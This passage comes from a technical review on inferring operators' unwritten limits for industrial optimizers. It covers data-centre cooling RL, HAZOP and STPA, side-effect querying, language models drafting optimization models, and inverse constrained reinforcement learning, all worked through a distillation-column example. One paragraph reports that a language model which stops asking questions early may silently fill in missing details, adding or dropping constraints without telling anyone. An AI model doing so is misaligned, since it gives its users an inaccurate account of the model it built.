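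The classifier also treats some points as outliers. In the artificial examples, Schweidtmann and colleagues used a setting that lets it exclude up to about 3 percent of the data. On a real plant, that could helpfully remove a few dangerous incidents from the permitted region. It could also remove start-ups, which may take up less than 3 percent of a year, and the optimizer would then be unable to act during a start-up.

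Later work relaxes or reshapes these regions. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull that lets the solution lie slightly outside the data. The paper's own method builds the hull from both the settings and the model's predictions, so it excludes a familiar-looking setting if the predicted result doesn't fit the recorded results. This guards against model errors within the range of the data, but it adds no information about a limit that the data don't reflect.

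### A data centre that combined both approaches

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined named limits with a penalty for unfamiliar actions in a commercial data centre in China. Every five minutes, their policy sets the fan speed and cold-water valve of each of 11 air-cooling units in a server room, for a total of 22 settings.

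The reward subtracts four terms from a constant. Two stand for energy, the cube of each fan's speed and the opening of each valve. The other two are penalties for temperature, one for the air in the aisles in front of the servers, which should stay below 25°C, and one for the air leaving each cooling unit. Zhan and colleagues added the limit on the leaving air after consulting the engineers on site. Each temperature penalty has the form

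ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

which is about 0.007 at 5°C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5 at 5°C above it. Both are therefore soft limits.

The policy then maximizes its estimated future reward minus two further penalties:

- The first is the squared difference between its action and what the old controller did in the same situation.
- The second applies when the policy's actions lead to predictions that break a symmetry of physics. A model of the room's heat flows should give consistent answers whether it runs forwards or backwards in time, and a mismatch suggests that the model is out of its depth.

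The second penalty lets the policy move somewhat further from past actions, as long as the model's predictions stay physically consistent. Zhan and colleagues needed this because the old controllers had varied their actions very little. They trained on 20 months of records from one server room and 15 months from another.

The data centre's operator first let the policy control only four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. Over about 2,000 hours in total, the units used 14 to 21 percent less energy relative to the servers' consumption, and Zhan and colleagues recorded no violation of the safety or operating limits. However, they compared selected periods of similar server load and ran the two-week tests of the new and old controllers one after the other, which weakens the comparison. The 2022 cooling trials had a stronger design because they alternated controllers day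 by day.

Zhan and colleagues also compared several methods on a test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Conservative Q-learning and another learned controller saved energy but exceeded the limit too often. Conservative Q-learning penalizes unfamiliar actions, but in this test that was not enough to protect even an explicit limit.

Over the 2,000 hours, the system kept to the limits people were watching. The reward has no humidity term, though the rooms have humidity sensors. If a change in cooling had made the air too damp or too dry, only the staff's attention and the pull towards the old controller's actions would have worked against it. Zhan and colleagues did check one side effect outside the reward. The policy tended to open the water valves further, which could have shifted load to the central cooling plant, but the plant's pump speed and water temperature stayed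 steady.

Retraining can weaken the protection from past data. Zhan and colleagues recommend retraining the policy on new records every few months to keep up with changes in the data centre. But the new records describe what the policy did, so the next policy will treat those actions as familiar. The same kind of drift floods the column when engineers re-centre a narrow range on the optimizer's latest settings. Keeping the original operators' records in the training data, with a fixed weight, would slow this drift.

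### Tuning an existing recipe

In batch production, operators follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps with numbers to fill in. A recipe for a tank might be to pump at a given rate until the liquid reaches a given level, wait for a given time, and then open the outlet. An optimizer that changes only the numbers can't skip or reorder steps, so it keeps any unwritten rule that the sequence enforces.

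*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* applies this idea to a simulated polymerization reactor. A learned policy chose 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, the reactor temperature in each phase, and the tuning of the temperature controller. In 50 test batches, it broke no listed constraint and finished more than an hour faster on average than a recipe with fixed numbers chosen by hand. When reinforcement learning controlled the flows and temperatures directly, only 58 of 288 trained policies completed all 50 batches, and the best of those broke constraints in 1.54 percent of states.

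The comparison shows that a recipe's structure makes learning easier and helps a policy keep to stated limits. The reward penalized violations of those limits throughout. The test provides less evidence about operators' unwritten knowledge, because the recipe was based on the behaviour of an optimizing controller with an exact model of the reactor rather than on the experience of a crew that had run a real reactor for years.

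The numbers in a recipe can also reflect unwritten limits. A slow heating step may protect a cold vessel from uneven expansion, and an optimizer rewarded for finishing early will shorten it unless somebody has set a minimum duration. Restricting each number to a range that experts have approved would help if the experts remember why the step is slow. A waiting time with no stated purpose is an obvious target for an optimizer, so someone should ask what it is for before allowing it to be shortened.

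### Where past operation is a poor guide

Methods that stay close to the data treat familiar operation as safe. Durkin and colleagues describe their penalty as a model of which actions are safe, but they trained it on runs with both good and bad tuning, including some that "verge on unsafe". They argue this variety makes the policy more robust. It also means the penalty won't discourage some nearly unsafe actions, because they count as familiar.

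Removing known incidents from the training records would help, but it wouldn't remove a dangerous habit that had not yet led to an incident. At Texas City, operators overfilled the tower in most start-ups, so an optimizer trained to stay close to those records would have been penalized for following the written procedure.

Plants can also change in ways their records don't show. At Torrance, the crew's steam flow was close to that of the 2012 job they used as a guide. A familiarity penalty would have detected the higher pressure in the main column only if that pressure was among its inputs. It could not have detected a thinning pipe like the one at Richmond, because flows and temperatures can stay the same even when half the metal is gone.

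Ageing also makes it harder to test a new policy on old records. The basic method of doing this, called importance sampling, reweights each recorded run by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

estimated reward = average of [recorded reward × Π π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

Bloor and colleagues identify two problems with the calculation. It assumes that the plant still behaves as it did when the records were made, but equipment wear can change that. Also, most industrial controllers always respond the same way to the same state. If the old controller set the steam to 19 and the new policy would set it to 18.5, the new policy could not have produced the recorded run, so the run gets a weight of zero and provides no information about the new policy.

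Staying close to recorded actions offers little guidance in a situation that the records don't cover. After an unusual failure, every available action may be unfamiliar, including the one an experienced operator would take. The optimizer will then choose whichever action its model scores as least unusual, which isn't necessarily the safest. Handing control back to people or to a simple backup controller would be better. DEPLOY-RL does this for a whole policy when the evidence is unclear. The backup also has to suit the abnormal state, which ExxonMobil's standby mode at Torrance did not.

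The last difficulty is that a company keeping strictly to past settings would give up even the gains from changes that bring the column no closer to flooding. At the Mitsubishi Chemical plant, a strict limit based on past data would have ruled out the lower column pressure that proved so profitable.

The plant would have recorded the same constant pressure if low pressure had been dangerous. Engineers need to know why operators kept to certain conditions in order to decide how far an optimizer may move from past operation. Flow and temperature data alone seldom reveal those reasons.

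## Asking operators for their constraints

Operators usually give an incomplete answer when asked "What are your constraints?", because they have to search their memory for every way the plant could go wrong. A plant with ten variables that can each be low, normal or high has 59,049 possible combinations. Judging one combination is much easier, because the operator only has to imagine running the plant that way. The facility managers in the cooling trials also found it easier to judge situations than to list limits.

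Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that catalogues of facts, rules and procedures do not capture what experts know, because much of it is tacit. They add that expertise often shows only in rare problems at the edges of a field. An operator who is asked a general question about running the plant has little reason to think of those problems.

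### When missing requirements come to light

Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, who gathered requirements through repeated meetings, emails, document reviews and site visits. One said that clients respond best to specific questions. Another said that people with hands-on knowledge of a process can be hard to reach. In a plant, those people are often the shift crews.

Many requirements emerged only when people had a solution to criticize. An analyst with more than ten years' experience said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model". When clients objected that a plan was impossible, the analyst would reply, "you didn't tell me that". Seven of the 15 described bringing out missing requirements by showing experts proposed solutions. One explained that a concrete solution makes people ask, "does this actually work for me?"

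The 99 percent figure is an impression rather than a count. The researchers recruited six of the 15 interviewees through personal connections, and they asked developers about past projects but did not interview the clients. Still, the finding suggests that a plant can easily test an optimizer by showing operators its proposed settings before it controls anything. In the column example, an operator who saw a feed of 100 and steam of 20 would object at once.

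Like an advisory stage, this test finds only the limits that the proposed settings cross. With the 90-unit pump, for example, the operator would have no reason to mention flooding. Engineers should therefore also show the operator solutions for other prices, feeds and equipment.

### Interviewing operators about a shift and an incident

An interviewer can start with an ordinary shift by asking the operator to go through the previous day's trends on the control screen and explain each change they made, including what prompted it, what they were watching, and how far they would have let the variable go. This brings out everyday limits, including rules that seem too obvious to mention, such as the pause between motor starts. It misses limits that apply only during start-ups or rare faults, and any limit that the plant did not approach that day.

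The interviewer should repeat the exercise with operators from other crews. If one crew keeps a valve below 80 percent and another opens it fully without trouble, the limit may be a habit. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may avoid disagreeing with one another in public, so it makes sense to interview them separately before bringing them together. Rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill, and the most capable people may be too busy or too quiet to volunteer.

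The critical decision method is better suited to rare conditions. It asks an expert to retell a difficult incident in several passes:

1. The operator chooses an event they handled, such as a night when the column nearly flooded, and tells the story from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer and the operator arrange the events on a timeline.
3. They return to each decision. The interviewer asks what the operator saw or heard, what they expected to happen, and what else they considered doing.
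4. The interviewer changes the facts: "What if the feed had been lower?" "What would a newcomer have missed?"

*Critical Incident Technique*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's guide to the older method this one is based on, recommends interviewing the person who made the main decisions.

The interview produces a list of the cues the expert relied on. For the column, these might be a swinging level at the base and a slowly rising pressure difference. Engineers can then look up both measurements for that night and turn a judgement made by feel into a rough threshold.

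Klein and MacGregor used the method with fire commanders, among others, and say it captures details that other methods typically miss, though they are assessing a method they developed. It also depends on somebody having noticed the danger, which the staff at Longford had not.

A limit that operators describe can still be lost when it is translated into mathematics. In *Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Landry, McArthur and colleagues designed a learned controller for a machine that cools part of a university laboratory building and reuses the heat. Operators and engineers explained that repeatedly dropping from two running compressors to none unnecessarily strains the machine. The plant's data showed that this happens when one of the temperature setpoints is too low.

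The paper's table of rewards accordingly gives such a drop a "very large negative reward", but the formula has no separate term for it:

reward = ε × ρ × (savings now) + (savings now − savings one step earlier)

Here ε is a weight, and ρ is 0 when no compressor is running and 1 otherwise. The expression in the second brackets is negative when the compressors stop and positive by about the same amount when they restart. The controller therefore incurs almost no net penalty for the strain of stopping and starting, though it forgoes some savings while the machine is off. Landry and colleagues had not yet run the controller, so how much this matters in practice is unknown. Showing operators a simulation of the finished controller would be a good way to catch such a gap.

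### Studying hazards with guide words and control actions

Interviews mostly cover what operators have experienced. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the plant's design to identify what could go wrong. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to chemical plants in the early 1960s. The team divides the plant into sections, such as the feed line and the steam line, and states how each should work. It then combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" with each flow, temperature or pressure. For every combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and what would prevent harm.

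Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method that treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives.
3. They ask when each control action would be unsafe. The danger may come from taking the action, not taking it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or too short a time.
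4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through a missing measurement.

HAZOP guide words work much better on the column if the team measures deviations from the crew's usual settings, a feed of 90 and steam of 19, than from the written limits. If the team treats the written limits as the intended range, "more feed" means more than 100, which the pump cannot deliver, and "more steam" means more than 30, which the boiler cannot supply. The team could then move on without discussing flooding, which happens inside that range.

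| Method | Question | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | What if the feed rises above 100? | The pump can't deliver that much. |
| HAZOP | What if the feed rises and the steam stays at 19? | The column floods above 93. |
| HAZOP | What if the steam rises and the feed stays at 90? | The column floods above 20. |
| STPA | When is it dangerous to raise the feed? | When the steam is already high. |
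| STPA | Does the order of changes matter? | Cut the steam before raising the feed. |

The two answers about flooding give two points on the boundary, (93, 19) and (90, 20). If the boundary is a straight line, these points determine it. Each additional unit of steam lowers the maximum feed by three units, so the limit is F + 3S = 150.

However, a team that records the answers on separate lines might enter them as separate limits, F ≤ 93 and S ≤ 20. If customers paid enough for extra purity, the optimizer would run the column at both limits, F + 3S would reach 153, and the column would flood. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that a HAZOP focused on individual sections can miss scenarios with causes in more than one section.

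Asking the STPA questions shows that the danger depends on both flows, but it doesn't provide the numbers. It also shows that the order in which the flows change matters. Suppose the optimizer moves the column from a feed of 87 and steam of 20.5 to a feed of 92 and steam of 19. Both settings keep F + 3S below 150. If the steam changes first, the total temporarily falls to 144, but if the feed changes first, it rises to 153.5. An optimizer that checks the limit only at the final settings would not prevent that rise.

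Heikkilä and colleagues point out that HAZOP assumes a system working as intended does not cause accidents, whereas STPA also covers harm caused by systems that are working as intended. An optimizer that chooses a feed of 100 and steam of 20 has not malfunctioned, so STPA is the more natural method for finding its missing limits.

This advantage was small when Heikkilä and colleagues compared the methods on a planned system of driverless container carriers. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP. The two groups took similar amounts of time and found mostly similar scenarios. The comparison relied on the participants' judgement rather than counts, and it covered a container terminal, not a chemical plant. Teikari, in a 2014 review of hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems, reports that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that traditional methods missed.

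Such comparisons can show what one method finds and another misses, but not what both miss, because nobody has a complete list. The result also depends on who takes part, as it did with corrosion at Richmond, because neither guide words nor control diagrams can supply knowledge that nobody on the team has.

### Choosing the most informative question

Operators have limited time, so it helps to ask the questions that matter most. Suppose a hazard study shows that F + 3S must stay below a limit c that nobody can state. The engineers think any value from 130 to 170 is equally likely. They show an operator proposed settings and ask, "Would you run this?"

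If p is the probability of a yes, the expected information from a reliable answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no question yields the most information, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The optimizer's choice has F + 3S = 160, which the engineers think has a 25 percent chance of being acceptable, so asking about it yields 0.81 bits. Asking about settings with F + 3S = 150 yields a full bit. Each further question can halve the remaining range, and six questions narrow it from 40 units to less than one. If operators answer wrongly one time in ten, each question yields at most 0.53 bits, so the engineers need roughly twice as many questions.

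The wording of the question affects the limit engineers get. Answers to "Would you run this?" will likely put the limit at about 147, because operators keep a margin, while answers to "Would the column flood?" should put it at about 150. Engineers need both numbers and need to know which is which, or they may add a second margin to the first. They should also ask why operators reject a setting, since operators sometimes object only because it is unfamiliar.

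A single pair of settings also doesn't show how long the plant will stay at those settings or how it will reach them. An operator might accept a furnace temperature for an hour but not for a year. To ask about limits on wear, heating rates or the number of motor starts, engineers should show operators a planned sequence of settings with a time axis.

Reducing uncertainty is not worth much if the answer would not change the plan. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, therefore multiply two quantities when their software chooses a question about a missing number:

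score = (expected reduction in uncertainty) × (0.5 + 0.5 × importance)

The software estimates a number's importance by varying it, solving the problem again and measuring the effect. This is sensible in principle, but Sadeghi and colleagues found no clear benefit from including the estimate. Their tests were a weak trial of the idea because they had chosen which numbers to hide by a similar measure of importance, so most of the hidden numbers were already important.

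### Asking permission for side effects

The questions about c assumed that engineers already knew a limit existed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) does not make this assumption. The software it describes has a goal and a model of how its actions change the world, but no complete list of the changes its user would mind. It sorts the features of the world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about, which it leaves alone until the user gives permission.

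In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and the other routes involve opening a door, with or without moving a box. The software finds out which features are worth asking about by solving the problem repeatedly:

1. It assumes that it may change every unknown feature, and finds the best route. This route crosses the carpet.
2. It assumes that the carpet is off limits and solves again. The new route moves a box and opens a door.
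3. It repeats this with other combinations of these features off limits, until no new feature turns up.

A third box and another door never appear in any of these routes, so the software does not ask about them. If it may ask about only k features, it chooses the set Q with the smallest worst-case regret:

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

Here C is the set of features that the user would allow the robot to change, u(Q, C) is the value of the best safe plan after asking about Q, and Q′ is any other set of k questions. The regret is the most value the robot could lose by asking about Q instead of Q′.

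A plant may have no safe plan to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. To adapt their small example, suppose both ways of restarting a column send gas to the flare, but one also drains liquid to tank A and the other to tank B. There is a 50 percent chance that operators will allow the flare, and a 60 percent chance for each tank.

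It is tempting to begin with a tank, since a yes is more likely. But a no about the flare rules out both plans at once, and a yes leaves only the tanks to settle. Starting with the flare takes on average

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7 questions

because half the time a second question is needed, and 40 percent of those times a third. Starting with a tank takes 2.24 on average. Finding the best order exactly becomes slow as the number of features grows, but shortcuts in the paper came close to it in simulated grids with up to 14 carpets.

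Both papers assume that somebody has listed the features and that the user understands them. On the column, whether the method works depends on which features are listed. If they are only feed and steam, operators will say that the optimizer may change both, and it will then flood the column. If the pressure difference is also listed, the software can ask whether it may rise above its usual range, and the operators will say no. A practical version would list every variable the model can predict and ask about those that the optimizer's plan would take outside their normal range. It would still miss corrosion and anything else the model leaves out.

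The papers also assume that permission to change one feature does not depend on another feature. This assumption often fails in plants, where operators may allow more feed only when there is less steam. The 2018 paper discusses more detailed permissions, but they increase the number of cases to solve. The tests in both papers used simulated users who always answered correctly.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how to learn a penalty for side effects that the original objective left out, using human feedback such as demonstrations, corrections and rankings of several plans. Ranking plans may suit operators who find it hard to name a threshold. However, the paper defines side effects as immediate, which excludes the slow damage that operators often guard against.

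### Language models that draft constraints

Engineers can also have a language model produce the optimization model from a written description of the problem, which works fairly well when the description is complete. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model small enough for a company to run on site. With written hints and five attempts at each problem, it got 78.5, 92.3 and 91.0 percent of the problems right on three benchmarks. Before this training, its recurring errors included leaving out capacity limits and constraints that link one decision to another.

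OptiMind also runs its draft and uses the result to correct mistakes. In one case, a plan stored more than the available capacity, and the model fixed the faulty inequality on its next attempt. It could do this because the problem description gave the capacity. On the column, a draft without the flooding limit would run without an error and report a profit of 920.

Even benchmark descriptions are often incomplete. OptiMind reports that 41 to 51 percent of the problems in the three benchmarks needed correction or clarification, in some cases because data were missing. Where the training problems lacked data, a language model filled in workable values for experts to check. Inventing values is reasonable for an exercise, but on a plant an invented flooding limit of 170 would look as plausible as the true one.

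Manuals and shift logs also contain a lot of irrelevant text. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) rewrote 11 well-known problems without changing their mathematical structure. Claude 4 produced a correct model for all 11 original versions and for eight after a change of setting. When the rewritten descriptions also contained distracting or misleading sentences, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three language models tested, got only five right. Newer language models may handle such text better.

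It may be better to have a language model ask about what is missing. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 optimization problems from which they had removed objectives, constraints or other rules, an average of 1.78 per problem. The model could question a simulated user, who knew the missing facts but revealed them only when asked.

Opus 4.8, the best of the four language models compared, recovered all the important missing facts in about 58 percent of runs. The researchers' method keeps a list of possible gaps and asks about them one by one, offering suggested answers. It raised the success rate of another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51 to 67.5 percent, but it also raised the average number of questions from about two to ten. With open questions instead of suggested answers, the method succeeded in 54 percent of runs and stopped asking too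 early in 41 percent.

Stopping the questions early is dangerous because the language model may then fill in missing details without telling anyone. Ge and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem that doesn't specify whether the courier must return to the starting point. If the model assumes a return trip, it adds a constraint nobody asked for, but if it assumes the opposite, it may leave out a real one.

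A plant is likely to have more than two missing limits, so recovering all of them would be harder. The method with suggested answers recovered 69 percent of the individual missing facts. At that rate, if a plant had ten unwritten limits and the method found each one independently, it would find all ten less than 3 percent of the time. Real operators will also sometimes not know the answer, which never happened in the test.

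SAILOR has the narrower task of recovering numbers that a description leaves out. It compares each number in the drafted model with the text, flags those the text doesn't support, and prompts the user for the correct values. In tests on 1,723 problems, the final answer matched the correct one in 27.0 to 87.6 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, after an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions. These tests used a simulated user who always gave the exact value. Most of the difficulty lay in translating the description into a model. Using a weaker language model for that step lowered the match rate by 28 to 55 percentage points on the benchmarks that Sadeghi and colleagues report.

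If a description of the column said that "the combined load of feed and steam must stay below a safe value", SAILOR could query the operator for that value and get 150. SAILOR would have no guessed number to query if the description left out the combined load, because it does not add missing constraints.

A language model may still have learned in training that distillation columns can flood, so engineers can use it to prepare questions for a hazard study or an interview. But general knowledge does not include the point at which a particular column floods, and a model built from a description cannot be relied on to include a requirement that the description lacks. Engineers should therefore require a source for every drafted constraint, such as a sentence in the manual or an operator's answer, and have operators check any constraint without one.

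None of these four tests used a plant's manuals, shift logs or interview transcripts. Logs may be especially hard to use, because operators write them for colleagues who already know the plant. An entry such as "Column unsteady, cut steam" is good evidence of a limit, but someone still has to ask the operator who wrote it how they knew when to act.

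## Inferring constraints from operators' past behaviour

When experienced operators regularly pass up profit, they may be respecting a limit they never mentioned. In the column example, the written limits allow a feed F of 100 and steam S of 20, for a calculated profit of 920. The crew runs at F = 90 and S = 19 and earns 824. If the crew does this month after month, an engineer can look for a limit that would make it the sensible choice, even if nobody on the crew can state that limit.

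Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) automates this reasoning. It takes an assumed reward and demonstrations, which are records of states and actions while experts ran the process, and infers constraints that explain why the experts didn't get a higher reward. The result is an explicit constraint that can permit some unfamiliar settings and forbid others, whereas methods that stay near past data discourage all unfamiliar settings.

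### The ICRL loop

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat ICRL as a game between a learner that chooses policies and an adversary that chooses constraints. The game runs as a loop:

1. Find the policy that earns the most under the current constraint. In the first round, only the written limits apply.
2. Compare the states that this policy visits with the states in the demonstrations.
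3. Choose a new constraint that penalizes what the learner does and the expert doesn't.
4. Repeat until no candidate constraint separates the two.

In symbols, let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f over a run under policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Round n first solves

maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, cₙ) ≤ J(π_E, cₙ)

where r is the reward and cₙ is the current constraint. The algorithm then picks the next constraint from a set of candidates by solving

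maximize Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)]

where the sum covers the policies from all rounds so far. A further term, which keeps the constraint from jumping around between rounds, is left out here. The bound in the first problem is the expert's own cost, so the learner may go as close to the limit as the expert does, but no closer.

Suppose the only candidate constraints for the column are limits on F + 3S. In the first round, the learner runs at F = 100 and S = 20, so F + 3S is 160. The crew's value is 147, so the algorithm penalizes anything higher. In the second round, the learner moves to F = 91.875 and S = 18.375, which also gives 147, and the loop ends.

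The loop also ends if the engineers chose the wrong kind of candidate constraint. With limits on feed alone, the learner finishes at F = 90 and S = 18, which happens to be safe. With limits on steam alone, it finishes at F = 95 and S = 19, where F + 3S is 152 and the column floods.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints the loop produces yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint barely more often than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. That assumption fails if the true constraint is a limit on metal temperature and the candidates are functions of only feed and steam.

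### Why the method forbids what looks profitable

ICRL grew out of a statistical model by Scobee and Sastry, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The model assumes that experts usually, but not always, choose the more rewarding of their permitted options. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability that the expert produces a permitted run τ is

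p(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z_C

where Z_C is the sum of exp(r) over all permitted runs. The best constraint is the one that makes the recorded runs most likely. Since the experts' rewards are fixed, the only way to raise the probability is to shrink Z_C, which means forbidding runs that the experts never chose. Forbidding a highly rewarding run shrinks it the most.

Suppose a crew can choose between three plans with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses the second. With nothing forbidden, the model gives that choice a probability of 24 percent. Forbidding the first plan raises this to 73 percent, which is good evidence that something is wrong with the first plan. But forbidding the third plan as well raises it to 100 percent, even though the crew had an obvious reason to avoid that plan, its lower reward.

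Without a penalty, the method forbids everything the experts didn't do, so Scobee and Sastry subtract one for each forbidden item. In the example, forbidding the first plan raises the logarithm of the probability by 1.09 per demonstration, and then forbidding the third raises it by another 0.31. A penalty of 0.5 per demonstration would keep the restriction on the first plan and drop the one on the third. The size of the penalty is a judgement, and a large enough one would drop both restrictions.

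### Learning one constraint from several tasks

A better defence against excess caution is to watch experts do different jobs under the same constraint. An operator who maximizes output one month and saves steam the next will visit different states, and a state that they visit for either job cannot be forbidden. In the multi-task version of the loop, the learner finds a separate policy for each of K tasks, and the algorithm chooses one constraint for all of them:

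maximize Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(π_E,ₖ, c)]

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty, and the algorithm wasn't given the walls' locations. The researchers supplied expert runs to ten goals. From the runs to a single goal, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint for each goal separately and then combining the ten results also failed. When the algorithm learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real maze.

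In simpler, single-task tests, the algorithm recovered a speed limit and a boundary on the robot's position. The researchers made these tests easier by allowing only constraints linear in speed or position. In a plant, choosing the right variables may take most of the effort. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact limits, although the learned policy still outperformed the noisy expert and was just as safe.

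Demonstrations identify a constraint if only one constraint is consistent with them. Kim and colleagues give a very demanding condition under which this holds. To meet it for a process with finitely many states and actions, engineers need as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each policy must be optimal for its task, none may be a mixture of the others, and each expert must be giving up reward because of the hidden constraint. A column with 100 states and 10 possible actions would need 1,000 such policies.

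Kim and colleagues consider full identification of the constraint too strong a goal, so they prove a weaker result that suits practice better. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, following a constraint learned from enough tasks will be, on average, nearly as safe as what the experts do. On a plant, that distribution might cover ordinary changes in prices and feed, but it would not include the first cold restart in three years.

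### The column with a second feed

The counterpart of ICRL for single decisions is inverse optimization. It takes pairs of conditions and decisions, such as the day's feed quality and the settings the crew chose, and seeks an optimization problem that has those decisions as its solutions. Most work on inverse optimization assumes that the constraints are known and infers the objective. In *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025) instead infer the constraints for a known linear objective.

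One of their two measures of fit combines how far a decision breaks the candidate limits with how much better it could have been within them. Both parts are zero when the limits explain the decision perfectly. For the column, the second part is the profit the crew still appears to waste after the engineers add a candidate limit.

A cap on feed (F ≤ 90), a cap on steam (S ≤ 19) and a joint limit (F + 3S ≤ 147) would each permit the crew's settings of F = 90 and S = 19 and forbid the optimizer's choice of F = 100 and S = 20. None of these limits fully explains the crew's settings, because the crew uses one unit more steam than the purity limit requires. If the engineers treat that unit as a deliberate purity margin, the crew's settings are the most profitable ones available under each of the three limits, and the engineers cannot tell from the records which one applies.

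Now suppose the plant sometimes receives a feed that is harder to separate, so that purity requires S ≥ 0.3F instead of S ≥ 0.2F. The column floods at the same value of F + 3S as before. With this feed, the crew runs at F = 77 and S = 23.5. The table shows how much profit each candidate leaves unexplained:

| Candidate limit | First feed | Second feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 204 |
| F ≤ 90 | 4 | 116 |
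| S ≤ 19 | 50 | The crew breaks it by 4.5 |
| F + 3S ≤ 147.5 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
| F ≤ 90 and S ≤ 23.5 | 4 | 13.3 |
| F ≤ 90 with the first feed, F ≤ 77 with the second | 4 | 1.6 |

The second feed rules out a single cap on either feed or steam. If F ≤ 90 were the only hidden limit, the crew could have earned 116 more by running at F = 90 and S = 27, and the crew plainly doesn't keep steam below 19. But the separate feed caps in the last row, although wrong, fit better than the joint limit, as does a fixed pair of caps, one on feed and one on steam.

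The wrong constraints rank above the joint limit because the crew used more steam than it needed. Under a feed cap, a spare unit of steam wastes only its cost of 4. Under the joint limit, it also takes up room for feed, so the same habit looks like a bigger mistake. Treating the spare steam as a purity margin leaves the joint limit still slightly behind the pair of caps.

A third feed would show which of these constraints is right. If purity required S ≥ 0.25F, the pair of caps would allow F = 90 and S = 22.5, which puts F + 3S at 157.5 and floods the column. The joint limit would stop the optimizer at about F = 84 and S = 21. The separate caps would give no prediction, since neither was meant for this feed. The engineers could search the records for a feed of this kind or ask an operator whether they would run at F = 90 and S = 22.5.

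An engineer who knows that flooding depends on a weighted sum of the two flows can also infer the limit by drawing a straight line through the crew's two settings. This gives F + 2.89S ≤ 144.9, which is close to the crew's actual rule.

Ren and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity in a test on a synthetic power network with five regions, three power stations and five transmission lines. They gave their method the demand, costs and capacities, but not which of the ten possible lines existed. From 100 examples of how much each station generated, it found a network that reproduced every example perfectly but had four lines instead of five. A planner who relied on that network could be badly wrong about what would happen if one of the real lines failed.

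In a second test, Ren and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the network's constraints and compared methods on 200 new cases. The prediction error was 1.58 for their most flexible constraint model, 2.58 for a method that explained the same decisions with a quadratic objective, and 3.20 for their simplest constraint model. Explaining behaviour with constraints therefore helped only when the constraint model was flexible enough, but more flexible models also have more ways to fit the data.

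### Why a learned limit depends on reaction time

Even perfect demonstrations may yield a different limit from the one engineers expect. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened. The tube contains those states and every state from which even the best possible response might not prevent failure.

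Suppose a tank overflows when its level reaches 100 percent, and a surge can raise the level by 2 percentage points a minute. Operators need five minutes to notice a surge and close the inlet valve. Above 90 percent, a surge will make the tank overflow whatever they do, so the tube starts at 90 percent even though the failure set starts at 100.

Operators who reliably prevent overflows must also stay out of the tube, so their records look the same whether they follow the rule "never reach 100" or "never go above 90". Qadri and colleagues prove the general result that an expert who avoids the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. It is therefore impossible to distinguish the two rules using safe demonstrations, however many there are.

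They then prove that one round of an idealized ICRL algorithm recovers the tube. The algorithm compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state s:

ĉ(s) = ln(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

Here ρ is the share of visits. In the tube, the expert's share is zero, so ĉ is infinite and the algorithm marks the state as forbidden. Everywhere else, ĉ is finite. The proof needs three main assumptions:

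- The algorithm solves each step exactly and knows the expert's reward.
- The unconstrained learner visits every state at least occasionally.
- The expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally.

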